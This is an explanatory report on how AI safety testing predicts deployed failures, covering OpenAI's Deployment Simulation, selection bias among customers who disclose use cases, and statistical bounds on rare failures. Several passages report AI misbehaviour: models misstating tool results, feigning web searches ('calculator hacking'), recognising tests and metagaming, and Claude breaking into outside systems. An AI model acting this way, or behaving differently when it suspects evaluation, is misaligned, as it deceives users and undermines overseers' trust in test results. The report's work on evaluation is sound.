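OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026, provides the closest quantitative evidence on whether tests based on real use predict failures better than prompts selected for difficulty do. This replay method has a new model rewrite the last answer in old ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 types of failure, including disallowed sexual content, invented facts and false statements about what a tool had returned.

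The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covers nine types of disallowed content, so three changes from one model to the next gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts.

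Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose about 18-fold, fell by more than half, and then rose more than fivefold. Prompts that no model fails any more can't show that a new model is worse. The difficult prompts did fairly well on the other types of content, scoring 7 out of 10 against 9 out of 10 for the other method.

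The researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results for only one model, GPT-5.4, which accounts for 4 of the 13 cases. They revised those forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the data used to check them. The other nine cases are retrospective.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a lot in quality, as these five examples show. All the rates are failures per 100,000 answers.

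| Type of failure | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low, while assuming that it would behave like its predecessor would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The method was better at discovering calculator hacking. An automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

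Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation would be more accurate than assuming that failure rates don't change. The results didn't support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 types of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 types whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A provider can't rely on that pattern, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

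The simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's failure rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts did for six of the nine types of disallowed content. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. OpenAI reports that the typical forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

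These results are only indirect evidence for use-case testing. Deployment Simulation replays a random sample of traffic. OpenAI excluded Enterprise and API customers and every conversation with a file attached, so the sample included nothing like a claims agent reading invoices. Challenging Prompts is also an internal OpenAI test, not a public benchmark like AILuminate.

The insurer's test resembles Challenging Prompts, the method that performed worse, in one respect. Challenging Prompts consists of real cases selected because they had caused trouble, and a customer may well choose its examples in the same way. Deployment Simulation's advantage seems to come from sampling ordinary use, so the insurer would need to include claims picked at random from its files to gain the same advantage.

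### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently than it would in real use if it recognizes that someone is testing it. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

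Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. Second, they searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Third, they searched the same reasoning for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

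| Source of the conversations | Separate copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly pursues unwanted goals, and tests for reward hacking check whether it tries to get a good score without doing the task properly. The separate copy of the model often relied on obvious clues, such as questions that read like an exam or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working, which is why SWE-Bench scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The researchers didn't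 include AILuminate, but a model would probably recognise many of its prompts easily too.

A use-case test could look more natural than a benchmark because it has the customer's real instructions and realistic claims, but its safety precautions might reveal that it is a test. For example, the model might notice that every claimant's email address uses a fake domain, or that the claims history goes back only a few days. OpenAI warns that inconsistent answers from simulated tools can reveal a test even when the task comes from real use, and that newer models are better at noticing these inconsistencies. The low rates of test recognition for Deployment Simulation come from ChatGPT conversations, so they don't show that a claims agent with a simulated payment tool would fail to recognize a test.

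Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In December 2026, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. One possible explanation is that the model sees the warning as an artificial obstacle and assumes the examiner wants it to find a way round.

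If the claims agent reasoned like this, it might ignore the instruction "do not pay before the fraud check" in the test but follow it when handling real claims. The test would then overestimate the risk, and the provider might spend months fixing a problem that claimants never face.

The models that did better on OpenAI's test still tended to do better in production, so a provider might use such a test to choose between two models even if it doesn't trust the failure rates. OpenAI gave no figures for the gap between test and production results or for how closely the rankings matched, so it's hard to know how large a difference between two models should affect the choice.

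### What each method costs

AILuminate was expensive to build. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on it, and MLCommons paid for the prompts and hired two companies to label answers for training the grader. But testing another model costs little by comparison, because the prompts, software and grader already exist. Every developer and buyer who uses the results benefits from the same work.

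Deployment Simulation also has a high initial cost, mostly for building the software. After that, OpenAI can reuse its existing graders and conversations from its latest release. It can look for more failures by spending more on computing instead of having people write more tests.

Much of the skilled work in use-case testing has to be repeated for each customer. Hong and colleagues found that testing models on Epoch's own tasks took more work than most benchmarks, even though Epoch knew its own standards. In the claims example, two handlers each read 218 runs. At five minutes per run, this takes about 36 hours in total, not counting the time to agree on the harms, rewrite the claims and copy the tools. The same checking for 1,000 customers would take about 36,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 people.

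The provider could save money by reusing a simulated payment tool and some of the scenarios for several insurers. It would still have to ask each one what its policies cover and which payments it allows, because an approval that is correct at one insurer may be wrong at another.

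## Whether disclosed use cases represent all customers

Use-case testing takes so much work per customer that a provider will probably test only a small share of its customers' uses, and it may be tempted to treat the results as typical of the rest. If the model fails 0.1% of the time across forty disclosed use cases, its failure rate may be that low in business use generally, or the forty customers who volunteered may run unusually safe applications. In the second case, treating the results as typical would be an example of *selection bias*, the error that arises when the cases someone observes differ systematically from those they don't.

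### Who is likely to be missing

Regulated firms, such as hospitals, banks and insurers, often have zero data retention, which excludes them from the main sharing programmes. Many also have contracts that restrict what they can share. They probably have stronger controls than the average customer, so leaving them out could make the model's failures look more common than they are. But it would also hide some of the failures with the worst consequences.

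Firms that don't disclose their use cases include investment funds, and start-ups whose product is mostly the instructions they give the model. It's hard to guess whether these firms' applications fail more or less often than those of other customers.

Customers who use the model through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Bedrock, may have no direct relationship with the provider, so the provider may not know whom to ask for use cases. Some of these customers chose a reseller to keep their data in one place. When Anthropic introduced its retention rule for its strongest models in June 2026, AWS warned Bedrock customers that opting in would send their data outside AWS's security boundary, according to the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos and future models*. Customers who objected to that would probably also object to sending Anthropic test data, such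 as a set of old insurance claims.

A careless company that never tests its agent has no test set to share, may not know about errors such as paying a bill twice, and probably doesn't answer the provider's emails. Its applications are likely to fail more often than average, so leaving such companies out of the tests makes the model look safer than it is.

Customers who misuse a model won't disclose their use honestly. A company that uses a model to run romance scams might describe the work as customer service, and the provider would then build a test for work the company doesn't do. Use-case tests can't do much about this, which is one reason providers also monitor for misuse.

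The missing customers bias the estimate in different directions. Overall, volunteers seem more likely to make the model look too safe than too dangerous, because a customer needs some competence and a clear conscience to take part. This is a guess, and a provider would need evidence from its own customers to confirm it.

### How selection changes the failure rate

The size of the bias depends on how closely a customer's willingness to disclose is related to its failure rate. Let $p$ be the failure rate of a use case, and let $\pi$ be the chance that the customer discloses it. Assume for now that all use cases have equal traffic. The true overall failure rate is then $E[p]$, where $E$ is the average over all use cases, disclosed or not.

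If there are $N$ use cases, the provider can expect $N\,E[\pi]$ disclosures. Each use case adds its failure rate $p$ to the provider's total with probability $\pi$, so the expected total is $N\,E[\pi p]$. Dividing the total by the number of disclosures gives the failure rate that the provider should expect to see:

$$\frac{E[\pi p]}{E[\pi]}.$$

Strictly speaking, this is a ratio of two averages, but it is very close to the expected result when there are many disclosures. The bias is the difference between this rate and the true one:

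$$\frac{E[\pi p]}{E[\pi]}-E[p]=\frac{E[\pi p]-E[\pi]\,E[p]}{E[\pi]}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi,p)}{E[\pi]}.$$

The *covariance*, $\operatorname{Cov}(\pi,p)$, measures whether $\pi$ and $p$ tend to rise and fall together. If customers are less likely to disclose use cases with high failure rates, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low. If disclosure is unrelated to failure, the covariance is zero and even a small group of volunteers gives an unbiased estimate.

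If use cases differ in traffic, the same reasoning works as long as each one counts in proportion to its traffic.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a provider has 1,000 use cases with equal traffic. In 900 of them, such as writing product descriptions, the model fails 0.1% of the time. In the other 100, such as paying insurance claims, it fails 2% of the time. The average failure rate across all 1,000 is 0.29%. Customers disclose 20% of the low-risk uses but only 2% of the high-risk ones.

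| Group | Use cases | Failure rate | Chance of disclosure | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 900 | 0.1% | 20% | 180 |
| High-risk | 100 | 2% | 2% | 2 |

The provider should expect to see a failure rate of

$$\frac{180\times 0.1\%+2\times 2\%}{182}\approx 0.12\%,$$

which is less than half the true rate. The covariance formula gives the same gap, about 0.17 percentage points. High-risk uses cause 69% of all the failures but make up only about 1% of the disclosures.

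More disclosures won't correct the estimate if customers with low-risk use cases remain ten times as likely to disclose them. If the provider doubled both chances of disclosure, to 40% and 4%, it would expect 360 low-risk and 4 high-risk use cases, and the estimate would still be 0.12%. The provider might wrongly trust this estimate more because it came from twice as many customers.

Selection can also mislead a provider that only wants to know whether its new model is safer than the old one. The bias in that comparison is $\operatorname{Cov}(\pi,\,p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})/E[\pi]$, so it disappears if the change in failure rate is uncorrelated with disclosure. But suppose the new model fails half as often in low-risk uses and twice as often in high-risk ones. The failure rate among the disclosed use cases would fall from 0.12% to 0.09%, so the provider would release the new model believing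 it was safer, even though the rate across all customers would rise from 0.29% to about 0.45%.

### Bias within one customer's examples

Even if the provider measures each disclosed use case correctly, a customer that takes part still decides what to show. The insurer might disclose its travel claims agent but not a second agent that scores claimants for fraud. The insurer also chooses which travel claims to share.

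The same formula applies to that choice, with claims in place of use cases. If the insurer is more likely to send claims that once caused trouble, the covariance is positive and the measured failure rate is too high. If it avoids embarrassing claims, or sends only those with complete paperwork, the measured rate is too low.

Bias within customers can offset bias across customers. If every customer in the two-group example sent difficult cases that doubled its measured failure rate, the provider's estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.24%. This is closer to the true 0.29%, but only by luck, and the estimate would become less accurate if the provider corrected just one of the two biases. If customers instead sent easy cases that halved their measured rates, the estimate would fall to 0.06%.

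Bias in which claims an insurer sends is much easier to fix, because the insurer has all its claims and only needs a rule for choosing them. The provider could ask for every two-hundredth claim from the past year, in order of arrival. The sample should cover a full year because claims from January alone would include too many skiing accidents. The insurer could still send its troublesome claims if it labelled them, so that the provider could exclude them from the average.

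### What weighting can repair

If the provider knows how much of its traffic belongs to each group, it can correct for unequal disclosure by weighting each group's failure rate by its share, as it did with the insurer's types of claim:

$$0.9\times 0.1\%+0.1\times 2\%=0.29\%.$$

This gives the right answer on average, but the estimate for the high-risk group depends on only two use cases. In reality, high-risk uses wouldn't all fail at the same rate. Suppose half of them fail 0.5% of the time and the other half 3.5%, which still averages 2%. About a quarter of the time, both disclosed cases would come from the safer half, and the weighted estimate would be 0.14%. Both would come from the riskier half equally often, and the estimate would then be 0.44%.

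The provider may get fewer than two cases. If each of the 100 high-risk customers decides independently whether to disclose, there is a 13% chance that none does, and the provider would then have no failure rate for this group to weight.

Weighting also works only if the customers who disclose are typical of their group. Suppose the two high-risk volunteers are unusually well run and fail only 1% of the time. The weighted estimate would be 0.19%, which is better than no correction but still well below 0.29%. Weighting that corrects the share of insurers among the volunteers can't also correct for careful insurers volunteering more often than careless ones, unless the provider can tell the two apart.

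### Bounds without assumptions

A provider can calculate the lowest and highest possible overall failure rates without guessing how often the model fails in undisclosed uses. Suppose customers disclose use cases that cover 5% of traffic, and the model fails 0.1% of the time in them. If the model never fails in the other 95% of traffic, the overall rate is 5% of 0.1%, or 0.005%. If it always fails there, the overall rate is about 95%.

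The range shows how little the disclosed cases establish on their own. The upper bound is implausible, since customers would be unlikely to pay for a model that always failed, but the disclosed cases alone can't rule it out. Testing them more thoroughly wouldn't narrow the range, because its width is the share of traffic that customers haven't disclosed. If customers disclosed half of their traffic, the upper bound would still be about 50%.

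To get a useful range, the provider has to make an assumption about the undisclosed uses, and should state it. It could assume a limit on how much more often the model fails on them than on disclosed uses. If the model fails at most twice as often, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.2%. If it could fail ten times as often, the overall rate could be nearly 1%. In the two-group example, the model fails about 2.7 times as often on undisclosed uses as on disclosed ones, even though it fails 20 times as often in one group as in the other.

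A reader who thinks the provider's limit is too generous can then substitute another. This is more honest than reporting 0.1% with a warning that the sample may not be representative, which leaves the reader unable to judge how much the warning matters.

### Recruiting the missing customers

Providers can also try to change who takes part. With *quotas*, the provider decides in advance how many use cases it wants from each group and keeps recruiting until it has them. In the two-group example, it might aim for 20 high-risk uses. Only two customers would come forward on the current terms, so it would have to offer better ones, such as letting customers run the tests themselves and report only the counts.

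A quota reduces the reliance on two cases, but it doesn't address which customers volunteer within each group. A provider in a hurry might fill its quota of insurers with the 20 that were easiest to persuade, which probably have the best-organized claims departments.

*Random invitations* prevent the provider's staff from choosing which customers to invite. Otherwise, account managers might suggest their happiest customers. The provider could draw names at random from its billing records, giving customers with more traffic a higher chance of selection. For customers who come through a reseller, the reseller would have to draw the names and pass on the invitations.

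Customers can still refuse, so random invitations don't make the final sample random. For an April 2026 survey about work and AI, Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but its June 2026 *Economic Index* report warns that those who completed the survey may differ from those who didn't. Anthropic also excluded people who rarely used Claude, to make its usage figures more reliable. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 respondents, although management tasks account for only 4% of Claude sessions. Selection explains at most part of that gap, because managers also use Claude for other kinds of work.

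The main benefit of random invitations is that the provider knows who refused. It can compare their size, industry and choice of model with those of the customers who accepted, and it can ask those who refused again.

*Following up refusals* works best if the provider concentrates on a few of them. Suppose it invites 100 customers with equal traffic. Thirty accept, and their use cases fail 0.1% of the time. The provider picks 20 of the 70 refusers at random and makes a serious effort to win them over, with stricter confidentiality terms, a smaller request and a phone call from someone who can answer legal questions. If all 20 agree and their use cases fail 0.5% of the time, they can stand in for all 70:

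$$0.3\times 0.1\%+0.7\times 0.5\%=0.38\%.$$

If only 10 of the 20 agree, they can represent about half of the refusers, or 35 customers. The provider still knows nothing about the other 35, so the bounds run from about 0.2% to 35%. This range is wide, but the provider now has to make an assumption about 35 customers instead of 70.

Comparing customers who agreed to disclose at once with those who needed persuading gives a rough guide to the customers who never agreed. If the model fails 0.1% of the time on the first group's use cases and 0.5% on the second's, its failure rate may well be higher still for customers who never agreed. If the two rates are about the same, selection bias is probably a smaller problem. The guide is only rough because customers who refuse for legal reasons may have little in common with those who refuse because they have something to hide.

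Each of these remedies costs money, and it makes sense to spend most of that money on high-risk uses. In the two-group example, another 50 tests of product descriptions would barely change the estimate, but 10 more high-risk tests could change it a lot.

### Usage statistics as a sampling frame

A *sampling frame* is a list or description of the whole population from which a sample comes. Weighting requires one because the provider must know what share of its traffic each group represents. The Anthropic Economic Index probably has the most detailed published figures on business use of a model. Its reports classify samples of Claude conversations and API traffic by task.

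For its January 2026 report *Economic primitives*, Anthropic sampled one million API records from a week in November 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 52% of the records, and office and administrative tasks made up 15%.

Suppose a provider with the same mix of traffic has 100 disclosed use cases. Seventy are coding tools with a failure rate of 0.1%, five are office tasks with a rate of 1%, and the other 25 have a rate of 0.3%. The simple average is about 0.2%. Weighting by the traffic shares in the report raises it to 0.3%, mainly because office tasks now count three times as much. Elsewhere, the same report gives the shares as 46% for coding and 13% for office tasks, but using these would hardly change the result.

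The index covers the *first-party API*, which Anthropic defines as traffic routed directly through the company, so it leaves out customers of the cloud resellers. For the September 2025 report, Anthropic drew its API sample from customers who made up about half of that traffic. Anthropic doesn't explain in the report how the other customers differed. If they had stricter data terms, the sampling frame would be missing some of the same companies as the disclosed sample, and weighting wouldn't correct for their absence.

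Privacy rules also hide rare uses. The system behind the September report removes any detailed category with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts, so a dangerous task that only 30 companies give the model would not appear as its own category, however much traffic it had.

Another problem is that each API record covers a single request and response, not a whole task. If the insurer's agent makes 40 requests to settle a claim, that claim counts 40 times, while a product description written with one request counts once. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) notes that Claude Code splits work into small requests that the classifier labels as separate tasks. A provider that wants to know how many claims go wrong would first have to convert the number of requests into a number of claims.

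The categories describe types of work, which are a poor guide to risk. Office tasks include both arranging meetings and handling payments. One category in the January report, building and maintaining invoice processing systems, accounts for 0.24% of API traffic. This work could involve writing software that prints invoices or software that pays them. If all the disclosed office uses were harmless, giving them more weight would make the estimate worse.

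The mix of uses also changes quickly. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks grew from 28% to 33% of API traffic. Automated sales outreach and automated financial trading each at least doubled their share in three months. The trading category includes monitoring markets and proposing investments, so a provider that weighted its February tests by November usage would have undercounted a use that could clearly cause harm.

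Outsiders also can't check the figures. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what the companies publish. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools seven sets of conversations that users agreed to share. Because those users are also volunteers, the project can offer only a second biased view. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers doesn't solve the problem either, because it left out business customers.

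A provider knows more about its customers than it publishes, including their industries and spending. It could combine these records with the task categories to make its own estimates. It could also add a question or two to the account form, such as whether the model can move money or change records without a person's approval. The answers would divide customers by risk much better than a label like "office tasks" does.

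### OpenAI's experiment with volunteers' conversations

OpenAI has tested how well volunteers' data can stand in for real use, though only for chat. The data came from WildChat, a public set of one million conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The volunteers got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to let researchers publish their conversations. This arrangement resembles OpenAI's offer of free tokens to businesses that share their traffic, and there was no reason to expect the WildChat volunteers to be typical users.

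In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in each. An automated grader checked for 19 types of failure. The researchers then compared the failure rates with those in at least about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

Tests on the old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful, generally showing whether a failure was rare or common in real use. They also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate that OpenAI later found in real use, even though the models in the original conversations had never done it.

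The individual forecasts were imprecise, however. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real failure rate, so if the forecast from WildChat was 0.1%, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.1%.

Williams and colleagues made forecasts about three of the models using either WildChat or recent production conversations. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with production data, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

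Forecasts were worst for failures that involve tools or long tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned or claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for six such types were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error they give for all eight types of misalignment, a factor of 3.6, because the eight include these six. The two figures presumably use different measures. A separate statistical test also found significantly worse forecasts for the six types, so it is fairly clear that forecasts were worse for them, but not by how much.

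### Changed inputs and imperfect test environments

A forecast can be wrong because the test conversations differ from real ones, or because the test setup differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes for GPT-5.4 by running it on two sets of production conversations, one from when GPT-5.4 was in use and one from when its predecessor, GPT-5.2, was.

| Comparison | What could cause a difference |
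|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 retested on its own conversations, against its real failure rate | The test environment |
| GPT-5.4 tested on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 retested on its own | The inputs |
| GPT-5.4 tested on GPT-5.2's conversations, against its real failure rate | Both |

From these comparisons, the researchers found that the largest errors, such as the 21-fold one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the test environment. They suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate test answers and the software behind the live product.

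The two errors can also offset each other. If a faulty environment halved the measured failure rate and the older conversations raised it by 50%, the forecast would be only 25% too low. Fixing only the environment would then make the forecast worse, leaving it 50% too high, as with the two kinds of selection bias.

This suggests that a provider with a fixed budget should copy its customers' tools properly before it addresses small differences between their examples and their current work. Differences between customers may still matter, because Williams and colleagues measured only a mild change in inputs. Both sets of conversations came from the same product and the same kinds of users, about six weeks apart. An insurer's claims and a furniture shop's delivery questions have much less in common.

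Even within one product, the rate of a typical type of failure varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of this may be because OpenAI changed the model's instructions. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations, and a provider with two-year-old examples from a customer should be at least as cautious.

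### Why business uses may be harder to predict

The WildChat result is encouraging because it came from unpromising data. The volunteers' conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds contained no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. If such data can forecast failures to within a factor of 2.44 on average, recent business tasks might seem likely to do better.

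But the real conversations in the comparison also came from people who had agreed to share their data. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT traffic only from users who allowed OpenAI to train on it to improve its models. Their comparison therefore shows that one group of consenting chat users can represent another, but not whether either group resembles the people who refused. A provider would need that kind of evidence to know whether customers who disclose their use cases resemble those who don't.

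Business traffic also differs from chat. In Anthropic's January 2026 figures, 74% of API use was for work, compared with 46% on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. In 64% of API records, the customer handed the model a task with little or no back-and-forth, twice the share on Claude.ai. A chat user can object to a wrong answer, but an automated claims department may send it straight to the payment software. Many of these uses also rely on tools, and WildChat did worst on failures involving tools.

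Outside researchers who studied Claude conversations found that WildChat is not always representative, even of chat users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that one of those teams, from Stanford, found that over half of the Claude conversations it studied involved handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. WildChat seems a poor place to look for mistakes in such work, since thousands of its conversations are just greetings.

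OpenAI also had the advantage of testing a single product. It ran WildChat conversations with ChatGPT's safety systems, so only the conversations changed. But each business customer has its own harness, and the same model can be much safer in one harness than in another. Testing a model in forty customers' harnesses gives the provider no direct evidence about how it behaves in another customer's harness.

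A customer who refuses to disclose a use case leaves a bigger gap in business than among consumers. If one ChatGPT user refuses, thousands of others probably make similar requests, but if the only bank that lets a model approve mortgages refuses, the provider has no examples of that job.

Finally, OpenAI could check its forecasts against real traffic from some customers, though not those with zero data retention. It would forecast failure rates from the disclosed use cases, then ask a random group of customers who hadn't disclosed anything to run an automated grader on their own logs and report only the totals. If the forecasts were off by a factor of two, OpenAI could reasonably use them for similar customers, but an error of a factor of twenty would show that the customers who disclosed use cases were a poor guide to everyone else.

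## What the results can support in a risk assessment

Before a provider releases a model, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may want to cite its use-case tests as evidence. These tests are good evidence that a failure can happen. They support an estimate of how often it happens only with further assumptions, and they do little by themselves to show that it is rare enough to accept.

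### Possible, measured, acceptable

One confirmed failure proves that the system can fail in that way. If the claims agent approves an excluded claim because of white text in an invoice, it has that weakness even if the insurer's choice of examples was biased. The tester mainly has to rule out a fault in the test, such as a simulated claims history that never recorded the first payment. The insurer can check for such a fault by repeating the claim in a test copy of its real system.

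The insurer's estimated failure rate of 0.25% depended on assumptions about how common hidden instructions are, how realistic the simulated tools were and how many failures the grader missed. The insurer could still use the figure for planning if it kept these assumptions in mind. To apply the figure to other customers, the provider would also have to assume that their agents resemble the insurer's.

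Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on the number of tasks and the harm each failure does. If the insurer handles 200,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.25% means 500 failures. If all 500 were overpayments of 300 euros, they would cost the insurer 150,000 euros, which it could weigh against what the agent saves. But if five of them were letters that revealed someone's psychiatric treatment, the claimants would bear the harm without having been asked whether the rate was acceptable. A provider with thousands of customers has to make this judgement for jobs that customers have not described to it.

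Outsiders can check the judgement more easily if the provider sets its limits before it sees the results. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, asks the companies that sign it to describe and justify their criteria for accepting severe risks. They have to confirm the document containing these criteria at least two weeks before they put a model on the market.

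### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the provider tests a model on 40 disclosed use cases, runs each one 250 times, and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. To find out how far above, the provider can calculate the highest rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time. If all 10,000 runs are independent and each fails with probability $p$, then

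$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{10{,}000}=0.03\%.$$

If a test produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. For example, 10,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.03%. If customers gave the model 10 million such tasks a month, a rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 failures.

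The runs are unlikely to be independent, though, because all 250 runs of the insurer's use case share the same instructions, tools and policy wording. The design effect introduced earlier for repeated runs of one claim also applies here. If the correlation between runs of the same use case is 0.05, the design effect is $1+249\times0.05=13.45$. The 10,000 runs then provide only as much information as about 743 independent runs, and the upper bound rises to about 0.4%.

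An example shows why such a small correlation matters so much. Suppose that 7% of all use cases have a flaw that makes the model fail 5% of the time, and that the model never fails in the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.35%. If one of the 40 tested use cases had the flaw, its 250 runs would produce about a dozen failures, and the provider would almost certainly notice. But there is about a 5% chance that none of the 40 has the flaw, in which case running them more times would not reveal it.

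| Correlation between runs of one use case | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 2,865 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 743 | 0.40% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

The provider can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures. It has to use an estimate from earlier tests or publish the bound for several possible correlations, as in the table. The bound also depends on how failure rates vary between use cases. The beta-binomial, a standard model in which they vary more smoothly than in the example, gives a bound of about 0.15% for the same correlation of 0.05.

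With that correlation, doubling the runs to 500 per use case would lower the approximate bound only from 0.40% to 0.39%. Spreading the original 10,000 runs over 400 use cases would lower it to about 0.07%. Computing time costs much less than recruiting 360 more customers, so a provider will be tempted to add runs instead, which would make the test look bigger but hardly improve the evidence.

All these bounds assume that the 40 use cases are a random sample and that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 62%, as in the insurer's test, the bound of 0.4% becomes about 0.65%.

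A search that finds no new cases is more convincing if it also finds the known ones. In its second search for incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems, Anthropic scanned for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. If a use-case test finds no failures, a provider could run a similar check by planting some known failures among the transcripts and seeing whether the test finds them.

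### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 200,000 tasks, the provider would need about 600,000 independent runs without that failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to learn about rare failures from far fewer inputs.

Each input has some underlying chance of causing a failure on any given run, which Jones and colleagues call its *elicitation probability*. One claim might make the agent fail once in 10,000 runs and another once in a billion. The agent would probably get through 250 runs of either without failing, although the first is much more dangerous. A tester who can measure these small probabilities can see how close the agent comes to failing, even if no test run fails.

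Most of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous inputs, and a larger sample usually contains worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that this happens in a fairly regular way. Let $q_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one input in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$,

$$-\ln q_n\approx c\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ and $\beta$ are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest inputs in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. If the highest scores follow a *Gumbel* distribution, a common pattern for extreme values, then plotting the score against the logarithm of $n$ gives roughly a straight line. The tester extends that line to larger numbers of inputs.

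Suppose one claim in 100 makes the insurer's agent fail at least 0.01% of the time, and one in 1,000 makes it fail at least 0.1% of the time. Then $-\ln q_n$ is 9.2 for $n = 100$ and 6.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, so making $n$ ten times larger multiplies it by 0.75.

| One claim in | $-\ln q_n$ | Chance of failure on that claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.56% |
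| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2.1% |

So the worst claim in 100,000 would make the agent fail about once in every 50 attempts. The tester can also combine the probabilities to forecast the chance of at least one failure, which matters when a single failure would be a disaster. This chance can be high even if each claim is unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 claims each have a 0.001% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

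Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The four models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, not just the riskiest. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

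This method would be harder to apply to the claims agent. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated runs by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular dangerous sentence or keyword. A wrongful payment can result from a dozen steps and isn't defined by any single sentence. The provider could stop the agent just before its decision and calculate the chance that it writes an approval, but this would miss failures that begin earlier, such as looking up the wrong policy.

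The method also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones. The provider could therefore use 40 disclosed use cases to forecast failures across a much larger volume of those 40 customers' work, but not in other customers' work. The simulated attackers in the study didn't adapt to the model's answers, whereas a real fraudster would. Because the forecast relies on the ten riskiest inputs, a single badly written test claim could distort it.

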